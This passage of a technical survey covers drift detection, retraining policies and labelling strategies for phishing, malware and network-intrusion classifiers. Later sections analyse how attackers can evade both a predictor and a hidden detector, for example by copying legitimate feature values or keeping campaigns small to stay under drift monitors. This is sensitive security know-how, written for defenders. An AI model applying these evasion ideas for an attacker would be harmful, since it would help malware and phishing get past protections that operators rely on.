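- A rule of the chosen type must classify every item correctly. Two items with the same features then always have the same label, which rules out data nullification by assumption.
- Training must find the classifier with the fewest errors. This is hard to ensure for many types of model.

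The second requirement is the hardest to meet in practice. If the best available rule is wrong on a share η of both the training and the new items, no method can guarantee that the error rate and the rejection rate will both be below √(η/8). The Louisville model with all the phishing features was wrong on 3.7% of pages. If no linear rule did better, no method could guarantee that both rates would be below 6.8%.

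Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. Half of the adversarial batch consisted of ordinary letters. The other half consisted of 3,000 copies of one misclassified example of each of eight letters, with a single pixel changed slightly in every copy. SelectiveNet, an earlier abstaining classifier that is trained without the batch, had an error rate of 77%, presumably counted on the altered letters. The simplified version trained a classifier to tell the batch from the training data and rejected the examples that looked most like the batch. At a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and misclassified few of those it accepted. Such a method can easily detect an attack that makes up half the batch and repeats eight images.

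### Detectron and D3M

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turns the same idea into an alarm called Detectron. It trains up to five new classifiers that must perform as well as the predictor on the training data but disagree with it as often as possible on a small batch of live items. Each one concentrates on the items where the earlier ones still agree with the predictor. Detectron repeats this on 100 batches of ordinary data to find out how much disagreement is normal, and raises an alarm if the disagreement rate on the live batch exceeds the 95th percentile of the rates on those batches. A second version replaces the disagreement rate with entropy, which measures how evenly the classifiers' average prediction is spread over the classes.

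Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, trains no new models during use. It is unrelated to the D3 detector. The last layer of its predictor gives a range of plausible scores for each item. D3M draws many sets of labels from these ranges and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the predictor. It needs no training data once deployed, which matters to hospitals that cannot keep sending patients' records along with a model.

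The table shows how often each test raised an alarm on batches of 10, 20 and 50 items, in that order. The batches came from three known shifts that had made the predictor less accurate: a newly collected set of photographs, tissue slides from other hospitals, and heart patients at other hospitals.

| Data | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 37%, 54%, 83% | 35%, 56%, 92% | 40%, 45%, 74% |
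| Tissue slides | 97%, 100%, 96% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 89%, 93%, 99% |
| Heart patients | 24%, 57%, 82% | 45%, 88%, 100% | 38%, 25%, 69% |

These are strong results for so few items, but the comparison favours D3M because its tests allowed false alarms 10% of the time, while the Detectron figures match those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a 5% limit. D3M's results on the heart data also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 items.

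D3M's more useful result is that it raised fewer false alarms than its rivals. In one test, a model was trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then monitored on later half-years. The patient population changed somewhat, but the model hardly became less accurate, and D3M raised the fewest alarms. In another test, a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 became less accurate on older ones, and all the methods detected the change.

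In the table's tests, every item in the batch came from the shifted source. If 5% of a phishing stream were malicious, a batch of 50 pages would contain two or three attacks, which could raise disagreement by at most about five percentage points.

### What the disagreement tests guarantee

The theorem behind Detectron is weaker than the results. If two samples of n items come from the same distribution, a fixed second classifier disagrees with the predictor more often on the first sample than on the second with a probability of at most

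p\* = ½ · [1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ],

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For ten items, p\* is 41%. A higher probability proves that the inputs have changed, but not that the predictor has become worse. The theorem also requires items that the second classifier has not trained on. Ginsberg and colleagues did not want to split a batch of ten, so the working version of Detectron trains and measures on the same items and depends on its 100 calibration batches to limit false alarms.

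The theory for D3M covers an idealised version that searches through every classifier that fits the training data. Its false alarm rate stays close to the chosen level, provided the training set is large enough. The number of live items needed to detect a harmful change grows in proportion to

1/(ξ − 2ε_f)²,

where ε_f is the predictor's ordinary error rate and ξ is the largest rise in disagreement that any of these classifiers shows on the live data. If ε_f is 5% and ξ falls from 50% to 20%, the test needs 16 times as many items. An attack that replaces a share m of the stream cannot raise disagreement by more than m. For a predictor with 5% errors, this guarantee therefore covers only attacks that make up more than 10% of the stream.

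D3M also comes with a lemma meant to prove that enough disagreement implies a loss of accuracy, but its condition cannot hold when the inputs shift. The lemma assumes that the labelling rule stays the same and that the total variation distance between training and live inputs is at most κ. It then requires disagreement between two classifiers to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is their permitted error on the training distribution. But disagreement between two classifiers is an event, and no event's probability can change by more than κ between the two distributions. So the required rise is impossible unless κ and ε are both zero. The tests still show that disagreement often accompanies lost accuracy, but the lemma doesn't explain why.

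### What carries over to a hidden detector

A weaker result needs no assumption about the drift and applies directly to Predict-Detect. If two models sort items into two classes and disagree about an item, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate. In the earlier worked example, disagreement settled at 41%. If the detector is wrong on at most 12% of items, the predictor must be wrong on at least 29%. The operator cannot be sure of the 12% limit without labels, so an alarm still needs confirmation.

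Predict-Detect meets some of Rejectron's requirements. It starts from labelled training data, and the labelling rule stays the same as long as the only change is that attackers alter their own pages. It is further from meeting the requirement for a perfect rule, because each model has only some of the features. On the phishing data, the less accurate model was wrong on 7.9% of pages even without an attack.

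Rejectron and Detectron search for a dissenting classifier after they have seen the live items, while Predict-Detect chooses one before the attack begins. In the Louisville tests, 47% of the phishing attacks also fooled a model trained on the hidden features. Some of those pages may still have differed from legitimate ones in a combination of visible and hidden features, and a search over all the features could have found that difference.

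Detectron's search takes more computation, since it may train five new models for each batch, whereas Predict-Detect needs only one extra prediction per item. But Rejectron's guarantee holds against an attacker who knows everything, including the algorithm, while Predict-Detect relies on the attacker not knowing what legitimate items look like on the hidden features.

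## When should the system retrain, and which samples should be labelled?

An operator can decide when to retrain in four main ways. The first is to retrain at fixed intervals, which needs no detector. The second is to retrain on every alarm, which relies entirely on the detector. The third, used in Predict-Detect, is to have analysts check each alarm by labelling some items, and to replace the model only if its accuracy has fallen. The fourth is to update the model slightly with every batch of labels, while analysts continuously label a share of the stream.

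### What each policy costs

Suppose T items arrive in some period, with A attacks and F false alarms. Each retraining costs c for each of n labels, plus R for computing, testing and installing the new model. While an attack gets through, each item in the stream causes an average harm of v, which is the malicious share of the stream times the harm from one missed malicious item. D items arrive between the start of an attack and the alarm, and W items arrive between the first request for labels and the new model going live.

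| Policy | Labels and retraining | Harm while attacks get through |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule, K retrainings | K(nc + R) | Av(T/2K + W) |
| Every alarm | (A + F)(nc + R) | Av(D + W) |
| Confirmed alarm | (A + F)kc + A[(n − k)c + R] | Av(D + x + W) |
| Continuous updating | sTc + Ur | AvG |

To confirm an alarm, analysts first label k items, while x more items arrive. With continuous updating, they label a share s of the stream, the operator makes U updates at a cost of r each, and G items arrive before the updated model blocks a new attack. The formulas assume that every attack sets off the alarm and continues until a new model blocks it.

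If the system retrains at fixed intervals, an attack that starts at a random moment continues for half an interval on average before the next retraining. Total cost is lowest when the number of retrainings is the square root of AvT / [2(nc + R)], so an operator who faces four times as many attacks should retrain twice as often. An attacker who works out the schedule can start just after each retraining, which doubles the average delay.

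### When the cheapest policy changes

The following numbers are invented. In a stream of 100,000 items, 10% are malicious during an attack and each missed one costs $2, so v is $0.20. A label costs $1. Each retraining uses 500 labels and costs another $200. If the detector catches 80% of the attack items, the alarm from the earlier worked example sounds after about 240 items. Another 1,000 items arrive before the new model is live. The check uses 50 labels and takes 100 items. Continuous updating uses 5,000 labels and 100 updates at $20 each, and needs 2,000 items to learn a new attack.

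| Policy | 5 attacks, 5 false alarms | 20 attacks, 5 false alarms | 5 attacks that the alarm misses, 5 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, cheapest interval | $12,850 | $27,665 | $12,850 |
| Every alarm | $8,240 | $22,460 | Up to $23,500 |
| Confirmed alarm | $5,090 | $19,610 | Up to $20,250 |
| Continuous updating | $9,000 | $15,000 | $9,000 |

With five attacks, retraining only after a confirmed alarm is the cheapest policy because the system retrains only when there is something to learn. Each attack adds $968 to the cost of this policy but only $400 to the cost of continuous updating, where the labels are already paid for. Continuous updating becomes cheaper at twelve attacks.

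In the last column, the attacks fool the hidden detector so often that disagreement never reaches the limit. At a malicious share of 10%, this happens if the detector catches fewer than about 32% of the malicious items. Each attack then runs until the next one begins, for up to 20,000 items, unless a false alarm exposes it. An operator who relies on alarms could reduce this loss by also retraining occasionally on a schedule.

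Whether to check an alarm before acting on it depends on how often alarms are false and how much harm an attack does during the check. Checking saves 450 labels and a retraining, or $650, for each false alarm, but costs 100v for each attack, where v is the cost of a missed item. If false alarms and attacks are equally common, an operator should skip the check when v exceeds $6.50.

In practice nobody knows A or F in advance. *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* (Regol and colleagues, 2025) treats the decision as a forecasting problem. According to *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026), Regol and colleagues' method uses a short history of the model's performance and the ratio of the costs to predict whether retraining will be worthwhile. This should suit a model that loses accuracy gradually, but it would probably do worse against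 an attacker who probes for weeks without affecting accuracy and then attacks.

### Retraining on detected drift

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) measured what an operator loses by retraining only when a detector reports drift. The researchers took 23,190 Android malware samples from five families, sorted each family by date and cut it into batches of 50. A classifier learned to tell one family, which changed over time, from a fixed set of samples of another. It trained on the first 30 samples of a batch and was tested on the other 20.

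Their best detector was a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around one batch and then counts how many later samples fall outside it. If the ratio of samples outside to samples inside changed by more than a threshold, they retrained the classifier. The results for a small neural network, averaged over 20 pairs of families, were:

| Policy | Accuracy | Retrainings saved compared with every batch |
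|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 82.5% | All |
| Retrained on every batch | 96.7% | None |
| Retrained when the one-class model detected drift | 94.9% | Over 65% |
| Retrained when a clustering method detected drift | 94.8% | Over 58% |
| Retrained when a statistical two-sample test detected drift | 93.8% | Over 69% |

Whether the extra 1.8 points justify retraining on every batch depends on how much harm an error does. A family with 100 batches has 4,000 test items, counting the fixed samples, so retraining on every batch avoids about 72 errors. It takes about 65 more retrainings, each with 30 newly labelled samples of the changing family, or roughly 27 labels for each error avoided. An operator would probably accept that much labelling to stop ransomware, but might not to filter advertising software.

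The experiment doesn't show that the detector chose good moments to retrain. The detector reported drift in about a third of the batches, but Berruz Chungata and colleagues did not compare it with retraining on every third batch, which would have used about as many retrainings. The detector received batches that contained only one malware family, so somebody must already have identified the samples. In a real stream, it would have to detect the change in a mixture of families and legitimate apps.

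Two other choices make the figures optimistic. The researchers tuned each classifier on the same samples they tested it on, which they describe as giving an upper bound on performance. They also chose typical detector settings after seeing the results, from among those with the best trade-offs between accuracy and retraining. Labels arrived immediately in every case.

### Constant adaptation

*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (Read, 2018) argues for updating the model continuously. Most stream methods treat items as independent, but if the distribution changes over time, the items around a given moment carry information about what comes next, so a model can follow the change. Gradient descent does this by making a small correction after each labelled item. Read prefers models that learn this way to ensembles of decision trees that have to discard what they have learned when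 a detector finds drift. In Read's experiments, the gradient-descent models adapted without a drift detector and were more accurate and faster.

The argument for continuous updating is strongest where labels are free, as in forecasting electricity demand, where the true values arrive an hour later. Labels for a phishing filter cost money, and continuous updating requires them even when nothing has changed. Attackers can also cause abrupt drift, which small corrections take time to catch up with. In the Louisville simulations, all the malicious items changed at once. Constant updates can also interfere with the alarm by training the predictor and the detector to agree.

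### Choosing stable features in advance

Another response is to train on features that change little, so that the model needs less retraining. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, argue that a system that repairs its model only after drift always lags behind the attacker. They score each feature of network traffic for stability before training, without labels or a classifier.

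The score, called t-robustness, compares the share of a feature's values that fall in each bin over time. One part measures the average change from one interval to the next, both in these shares and in the spread of the values. The other measures the average distance from the feature's first interval. The score is the lower of the two, after rescaling so that 1 means no change. If the typical connection becomes slightly longer every day, the daily changes are tiny, but the distance from the first day keeps growing, so the second part gives connection length a low score.

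A constant feature would get a perfect score but be useless, so Michel and colleagues also require that a trained model uses the feature enough. They drop close duplicates too. Some of the remaining features describe the network as a graph in which connections link addresses and ports. A port scan has to contact many ports, so the attacker can't hide this pattern without giving up the scan.

One study trained two classifiers, one on stable features and one on ordinary traffic features, using the first two days of a traffic collection from July and August 2016, and never updated them. It measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing, and suits data where attacks are rare. By the last interval, the model with stable features had averaged 60% of its initial score, and the model with ordinary features 38%. On data without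 drift, the stable features scored 0.975 and the ordinary ones 0.934, so using stable features did not reduce performance there.

Even so, stable features did not remove the need for retraining. At its worst, the stable model scored 0.07 and the ordinary one 0.03, both too low to be useful to an operator. Retraining on the most recent interval didn't reliably help, since recent data are a poor guide if later traffic is unlike them. In the interval where traffic changed most, a stable-feature model trained only at the start scored 0.32, but one trained on the interval just before scored 0.09.

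Michel and colleagues acknowledge that their score is computed only from the inputs, so a feature it rates as stable can still change its relation to the labels. An attacker may also have left a feature unchanged only because no deployed classifier used it. In a Predict-Detect system, stable features would be most useful in the hidden detector, where they would reduce false alarms caused by ordinary changes in traffic.

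### Labelling where the two models disagree

When malicious items are rare, a random sample of items to label may miss the attack. In a batch of 500 items with 5% malicious traffic, a random sample of 25 contains one or two malicious items on average, and more than a quarter of the time it contains none. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore propose disagreement sampling, which uses up to half of the available labels on items that the predictor and the detector classify differently, and the rest on other items in the batch. With 5% malicious traffic and 25 labels, disagreement sampling reached an f-measure of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for random sampling.

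In the earlier worked example, all 25 malicious items in the batch get past the predictor, and the detector catches 20 of them. The models also disagree on about ten of the 475 legitimate items, so about two thirds of the disagreements are attacks. Twelve labels used on disagreements would therefore reveal about eight attacks, while the other 13 labels would rarely find any of the five attacks that fooled both models. The gain from disagreement sampling comes from attacks that the detector already recognises, which it is very good at finding, and it is almost no help with the others.

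It also distorts the check on accuracy. Suppose that nobody has attacked and that the predictor is right on 95% of items overall, but only on half of the ten items where the models disagree. An operator who labels those ten and 15 others will find between five and six errors, which looks like an accuracy of 78%, and will confirm a false alarm. The remedy is to calculate accuracy separately in the two groups and weight each by its share of the batch. Disagreements make up 2% of the batch and agreements 98%, which gives

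0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 96% = 95%.

The f-measure needs the same correction.

### Choosing samples for malware detectors

Researchers studying malware detectors usually have no second model to compare against, so they select samples by other signals. Active learning means choosing samples to label for their likely benefit to the model. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, combined it with contrastive learning, which CADE uses to form clusters, and with a new measure of the model's uncertainty. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, tested whether simpler selection methods work with ordinary classifiers. They compared eight methods on 1.5 million Windows files and on 212,500 Android apps, of which 10% are malware.

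They moved through each collection in time order, monthly for Windows and quarterly for Android. At each step they tested the current model on the new samples, labelled a fixed share of them, added the labelled samples to all the earlier training data and retrained. The table gives average f-measures for a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) with its threshold set to flag 1% of legitimate software. The four values are for labelling 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the new samples.

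| Samples labelled | Android | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| None, never retrained | 78.1 | 66.3 |
| Random choice | 78.0, 80.1, 80.7, 81.4 | 76.7, 81.4, 83.1, 86.5 |
| Most uncertain, by entropy | 78.4, 78.5, 82.1, 83.6 | 68.3, 71.4, 85.3, 90.4 |
| Most unlike those already chosen (CoreSet) | 76.0, 75.6, 79.5, 81.8 | 64.8, 64.8, 74.1, 82.1 |
| Uncertain and varied (BADGE) | 80.1, 83.1, 84.0, 84.4 | 78.3, 81.9, 86.5, 90.3 |
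| All | 86.1 | 91.4 |

BADGE was the best method overall. It multiplies each sample's features by the model's uncertainty about that sample, so confidently classified samples end up near zero, and then picks samples that lie far apart. This keeps an analyst from using the whole labelling budget on near-copies of one hard-to-classify file. Choosing purely by uncertainty did eight and ten points worse than random choice on Windows at the two smallest budgets.

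Chance, or the way the program breaks ties, can account for two-point differences in the table. Minnei and colleagues tested three uncertainty formulas that rank samples in the same order when there are two classes, but the formulas' f-measures on Android at the 1% budget were 76.3, 78.4 and 78.5. BADGE's lead over random choice on Android is only two or three points, but it appears at every budget and with a second type of classifier.

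Minnei and colleagues conclude that selective labelling can cut the number of labels by up to 90% with little loss, but labelling the remaining 10% is still a lot of work. If the Windows files were spread evenly over two years, about 62,500 would arrive each month, and analysts would have to label 6,250 of them. At the 80 samples a day that Barbero and colleagues cite for an average company, analysts could label about 2,400 a month, or 4%. The choice of method makes more difference at that labelling budget.

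Nobody designed the malware in the two collections to beat these classifiers. Uncertainty would be a bad guide against the patient attacker in the Louisville simulations, who sends items that the classifier confidently accepts. An analyst who labels the most uncertain items first would reach these last, and BADGE would give them almost no weight. Random sampling would find them in proportion to their number, and disagreement sampling would find those that the hidden detector catches. This is a good reason to reserve part of any label budget for random samples.

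### Labels that the model gives itself

Minnei and colleagues also tested self-training, in which the model labels new samples itself when it is confident enough and then retrains on those labels. For example, it might label samples with a malware score above 0.9 as malicious and those below 0.1 as legitimate. No analyst is involved, so an operator could use it on thousands of samples a day.

Without new labels from analysts, self-training did worse than not retraining at all. On Windows the f-measure fell from 66.3 to between 55 and 61, depending on the method and on how many samples the model labelled. On Android the random forest lost up to three points, and a linear support vector machine lost up to nine. The model's errors become training data, and the next model repeats them with more confidence. A patient attacker would make this worse, since each successful attack would enter the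 training set labelled as legitimate.

Self-training helped when analysts had first labelled a small share of the new samples, less than about 2%. In this combined method, analysts label the samples that BADGE selects, and the operator retrains the model on them. The retrained model then labels some of the remaining samples, and the operator retrains it again. The gains were largest when the model labelled only 10% or 20% of the new samples itself. When analysts labelled more, the mistakes in the model's own labels tended to cancel the benefit. Minnei and colleagues report the combination that scored best on the test data, so an operator who had to choose one beforehand should expect a smaller gain.

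### Checking the new model before it replaces the old one

A confirmed alarm shows that the old model has become worse, but the new one may not be better, because Predict-Detect retrains on a few hundred labelled items, while the old model may have learned from thousands. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tested when it helps to compare the two models on a small labelled sample before replacing the old one, using classifiers of network traffic. They treat this check as optional.

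In one set of tests, alarms were raised at random while the traffic stayed the same, so every alarm was false. The old model had been trained on 2,000 flows of each class. The table shows how much balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on attacks and on legitimate traffic, differed from that of a model that was never replaced. The three benchmarks are public network traffic datasets.

| Policy | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
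|---|---|---|---|
| Always replace, 512 new flows per class | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| Replace only if better on 32 labelled flows | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Always replace, 2,000 new flows per class | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Replacing a good model with one trained on a quarter as much data lowers accuracy. A check with 32 labels avoided most of the loss, and so did adding 2,976 training labels to each retraining. When the new model had as much training data as the old one, the check gave no average benefit. The check is most useful to operators who can use only small training batches.

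Training on an even mixture of old and new data, a possible remedy for the shortage, was one to two points less accurate than training on new data alone when the traffic drifted. In a stricter repeat of the test, the loss was clear on only one benchmark. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also found that the new model must calculate its own feature scaling. On the drifting ToN-IoT stream, always replacing the model lowered balanced accuracy by 5.0 points when the new model reused the old model's scaling, but raised it by 1.0 point when the new model calculated its own.

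In an earlier series of tests, the strength of an alarm did not predict how much retraining would help. After each alarm, the researchers compared the new model with the old one over the next five windows of traffic. The new model's advantage had a correlation close to zero with the alarm's score and about −0.7 with the old model's recent accuracy, so retraining helped more when the old model had already lost more accuracy. The detectors in these tests compared input distributions, so the result may not hold for disagreement between two models, but it supports using some labels to confirm alarms.

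Replacing a model also has a price, which the operator can turn into a minimum improvement. If installing the new model costs λ_U and each classification error costs λ_e, then over the next H items it should replace the old one only if its accuracy is higher by at least

λ_U / (λ_e · H).

If installing a retrained model costs $200, each error costs $2 and the model will classify 20,000 items, it must lower the error rate by half a percentage point to recover the installation cost. The training cost doesn't affect this decision because the operator has already paid it.

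A random sample of 32 labels is too small to detect a half-point difference in accuracy between the old and new models. If the models disagree on 10% of items, only about three of the 32 labels help show which is better, and the measured difference has a standard error of 5.6 points. An operator could instead label 32 items on which the models disagree and multiply the result by their 10% share, which reduces the standard error to about 1.8 points with the same number of labels. A random sample of 32 is enough after a successful attack, when the old model may be 40 points less accurate than the new one.

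On recorded traffic in its original order, the check sometimes did harm. In 13 such replays, always replacing the model never did worse than keeping the old one. Three of them show the range, with gains in balanced accuracy over the old model:

| Old model trained on | Its balanced accuracy afterwards | Always replace | Replace if better on 32 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 Wednesday, tested on Friday | 51.8% | +35.3 | +28.8 |
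| CICIDS2017 Wednesday, tested later that day | 84.7% | +6.5 | +5.8 |
| First 20% of UNSW-NB15 | 82.9% | +8.4 | +11.1 |

When the old model had collapsed, the check held back some updates that would have helped. When it was still fairly good, the check did better on UNSW-NB15 and slightly worse on CICIDS2017. The researchers built a stricter test that limits the chance of wrongly declaring the new model better, no matter how often the operator looks at the results. In the first replay it kept less than one of the 35 points, because it almost never accepted a new model. An operator whose filter has plainly failed should not demand strong proof before replacing it.

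Random sampling finds few attacks for the check when attacks are rare. If 1% of traffic is malicious, about two thirds of random samples of 32 flows contain no attack, and analysts have to inspect about 100 flows to find one. In the researchers' simulation, inspecting flows that had already triggered an alert reduced this work by a factor of five to eight. They used these flows only for training and kept a separate random sample for the check, so that the two models were compared fairly.

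### Late and wrong labels

In the cost example, labels arrived almost immediately. If they are instead delayed by 5,000 items, the attack gets through for that much longer. The next table repeats the case with five attacks and five false alarms, and also includes Predict-Detect's default of ordering all 500 labels as soon as the alarm sounds.

| Policy | Labels at once | Labels 5,000 items late |
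|---|---|---|
| Schedule | $12,850 | $17,850 |
| Every alarm | $8,240 | $13,240 |
| Confirmed alarm, 50 labels first | $5,090 | $15,090 |
| Confirmed alarm, 500 labels at once | $7,240 | $12,240 |
| Continuous updating | $9,000 | $14,000 |

Labelling a small first batch is the best policy only when labels come back quickly, because the operator waits twice, first for 50 labels and then for the other 450. With slow analysts, it becomes one of the worst of the five policies, and Predict-Detect's default is the best, even though it wastes 500 labels on each false alarm.

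If a campaign ends before its labels arrive, the new model helps only if the next campaign is similar. Late labels also weaken the final check on an update. Labels from before the attack favour the old model, which was trained for that traffic, so the operator may reject an update that would stop the attack. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues give old labels as a possible reason their check held back useful updates in the replays, after a test ruled out an unlucky mix of classes.

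Random mistakes by analysts do the most damage to the confirmation step. If a share e of the labels is wrong, a model with accuracy a appears to have an accuracy of

a(1 − 2e) + e.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a predictor that is right on 95% of items appears right on only 86%. An operator who confirms alarms whenever measured accuracy is below 92% will then confirm every false alarm. The reference accuracy would fall by the same amount if the original training labels were equally unreliable, so the problem arises when hurried analysts label live items less carefully than the training set was labelled.

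Comparing two models on the same labels is safer, because label errors affect both. The measured difference shrinks to 1 − 2e of its true size, which is 80% here, but on average it keeps its sign. Wrong labels stay in the training data longest when the operator keeps the full history, as Minnei and colleagues did. An operator who trains only on the latest batch removes them at the next retraining but has a smaller training set.

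Consistent labelling mistakes do more harm than random ones. If a fake login page fools the analysts, they label every sample from that campaign as legitimate. The accuracy check then finds no loss, so an operator who waits for confirmation doesn't retrain. An operator who retrains without confirmation, whether on every alarm, on a schedule or continuously, trains the new model to accept the page. Attackers can also cause such mistakes deliberately by influencing the labels or the training data.

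## What happens when the attacker also targets the detector?

Predict-Detect depends on the assumption that an input that fools the predictor will usually not fool the detector. In the Louisville group's tests, between 32% and 67% of successful attacks also fooled a model trained on the hidden features, although the simulated attacker wasn't trying to fool that model. An attacker who suspects that a second model exists can try to fool both, learn from the operator's reactions, or corrupt the data that both models will be trained on next.

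### One change that fools both models

Suppose the detector checks five hidden features and flags a page if at least three of them look like phishing. When the attacker changes the visible features, some hidden ones change too. For example, shortening an address removes slashes. The table assumes that each hidden feature independently has the same chance of changing to its legitimate value. The last column uses the earlier example, in which the models disagree on 2% of ordinary pages and the alarm sounds when disagreement rises three percentage points above that.

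| Chance that each hidden feature changes too | Attacks that fool both models | Smallest malicious share that reliably sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 6.3% |
| 70% | 84% | 21% |

An attacker with some legitimate data can do much better than this. Suppose a hidden feature has the value 1 on 70% of legitimate pages. An attacker who collects 25 legitimate pages will correctly identify the more common value 98% of the time. If the attacker can set all five features to the values found this way, both models misclassify almost every attack, and the alarm doesn't go off no matter what share of pages is malicious.

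Only features that are hard to fake can prevent this. A phisher can see that most banks' domains are years old but cannot make a new domain older. The F-value ranking in Algorithm 1 measures how well a feature separated past pages, not how hard it would be to copy. An operator whose legitimate data are public should therefore keep some of the hard-to-fake features for the detector, even if the predictor loses accuracy.

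### What the operator's reactions reveal

Drawing a new split after each attack moves about half of the detector's features into the predictor, where probing can reveal their value. The phishing data have 46 features, so 23 begin hidden. The number that have never been in the predictor falls to about 12 after one new split, then to about six, three, and one or two after the fourth. The five-attack test used four new splits between its first and last attacks. What legitimate pages look like does not change between rounds, so an attacker who records what probing reveals can keep using it.

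An operator could limit this by dividing the features into three sets, rotating two of them and never using the third in the predictor. Based on the Louisville group's figures, a three-way split would reduce accuracy only slightly on the spam and CAPTCHA data, but the weakest model on the phishing data would lose about eight points.

Even a feature set that the predictor never uses leaks some information. A campaign that sets off the alarm soon stops working because the operator retrains, while one that evades both models continues for weeks. Attackers who repeat whatever lasted longest will therefore drift towards attacks that evade the detector, without knowing how it works. They get only one result per campaign, so they learn far more slowly than they would by probing the predictor.

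### Pairing malware classifiers with CADE or Transcendent

Yang and colleagues tested pairs of models, each made up of a classifier and a drift detector, against an attacker trying to evade both. A neural network classified Windows or Android files, and analysts inspected the 500 files that CADE or Transcendent ranked as most drifted. An attack succeeded only if the classifier accepted the malicious file and the file stayed out of those 500. They assumed the attacker knew 10% of the training data, which for Windows means about 1,760 legitimate and 470 malicious files. The attacker trained substitute models on these files and used the models to find one change that could be applied to any malicious file.

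The attacker could add to a file but not remove anything, so that the malware would keep working. On Windows, this left 17 of 2,381 features open to change. Even so, the success rate of attacks on the classifier alone rose from 78% to 100% on Windows and from 72% to 99% on Android as the permitted change grew.

Larger changes could make an attack less likely to evade both the classifier and CADE. Very large feature values produced files unlike anything in the training data. The classifier accepted these files with confidence, but CADE's network placed them far from the legitimate centroid, so CADE ranked them as more drifted.

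Transcendent could rate the same kind of file as typical, because it measures only the distance from a decision boundary. On the Windows data, attackers evaded both the classifier and the detector much more often when Transcendent used the classifier's own internal representation instead of CADE's. CADE's network is trained to keep the two classes far apart, which makes it harder to move a malicious file into the benign class. An ordinary classifier is not trained to do this, so a detector that reuses its representation adds much less protection.

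The fall in joint success is a weak defence by itself, because an attacker can stop at the size of change that works best. The attacker also optimised each change against only one substitute model, either a classifier or an autoencoder, so an attack designed to fool both at once might do better. The analysts also had a generous budget of 500 files, which was 8% of the month's Windows files and 12% of the Android ones.

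### Evasion with a small drift signal

*Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested whether malware could evade a classifier without causing visible drift when the attacker had complete knowledge of that classifier. The data were 57,293 malicious and 77,142 legitimate Windows files. The attacker could change every feature by up to a fixed number of standard deviations, and some versions of the attack penalized moving away from the original malware.

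They measured drift mainly with the Population Stability Index (PSI), which sorts values into bins and compares their shares before and after:

PSI = Σ (c − r) · ln(c/r),

where r is a bin's old share and c its new one. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as negligible and values above 0.25 as a large change. The results at a limit of 0.1 standard deviations were:

| Penalty added to the attack | Malware accepted as legitimate | Average PSI |
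|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 0.511 |
| Change in each file's feature proportions (KL divergence) | 52.7% | 0.378 |
| Distance of each file from its original | 3.1% | 0.076 |
| Difference between the whole batch and the original batch (MMD) | 58.5% | 0.299 |

The attack with the distance penalty caused little drift because it got almost no malware past the classifier. The 3.1% is the share of all malicious files that the classifier accepted, including any it would have missed without an attack, and a classifier with just over 95% accuracy could easily miss 3% that way. Acharya and Zhang conclude that an attacker has to give up success to keep drift low, and that the batch penalty makes attacks easier to detect. They base the second conclusion on a test with a much smaller limit. In the table, the batch penalty gave more success and less drift than the KL penalty. At a limit of 0.2, 94.9%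 of the malware got through with an average PSI of 0.333, well below the PSI of the unpenalised attack that succeeded 72% of the time.

The PSI values also seem inconsistent with the stated method, which compares the classifier's output for malware before and after the attack. If the share of malware accepted rises from 3% to 72%, two bins divided at the decision threshold give a PSI of about 3, and finer bins would give a higher value. The reported averages may therefore come from the individual features instead.

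A real monitor would also have a harder task than the one in this experiment, which compared malware with malware. An operator sees a mixture of malicious and legitimate files without knowing which are which. Suppose 5% of the stream is malware, the classifier wrongly flags 1% of legitimate files, and the share of malware it accepts rises from 3% to 72%. The two-bin PSI for the whole stream is only 0.03, which an operator would ignore. If half the stream were malware, the PSI would be 0.6. An attacker can therefore avoid this kind of monitor by keeping the campaign small, without needing a penalty.

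### Protection against one kind of attack

Regular retraining doesn't make a detector hard to evade, either. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studies AdvDA, a malware classifier that adapts to new files every month using 500 labelled examples. It has no separate drift detector. During training, a second network learns to distinguish old files from new ones, while AdvDA learns a representation that prevents that network from doing so. This lets AdvDA apply what it learned from old malware to new malware.

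AdvDA turns each file into an image. One attack had full knowledge of the model and changed every pixel slightly, by at most 2 or 8 of 255 brightness levels. The other, MalGuise, rewrote the program itself while preserving its function and saw only the model's scores. Li and colleagues then retrained AdvDA on attacked files, in several versions. These are averages over five months of 2024:

| Training | Success of the stronger pixel attack | Success of MalGuise | Malware detected without an attack |
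|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AdvDA | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Weaker pixel attack, old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Stronger pixel attack, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

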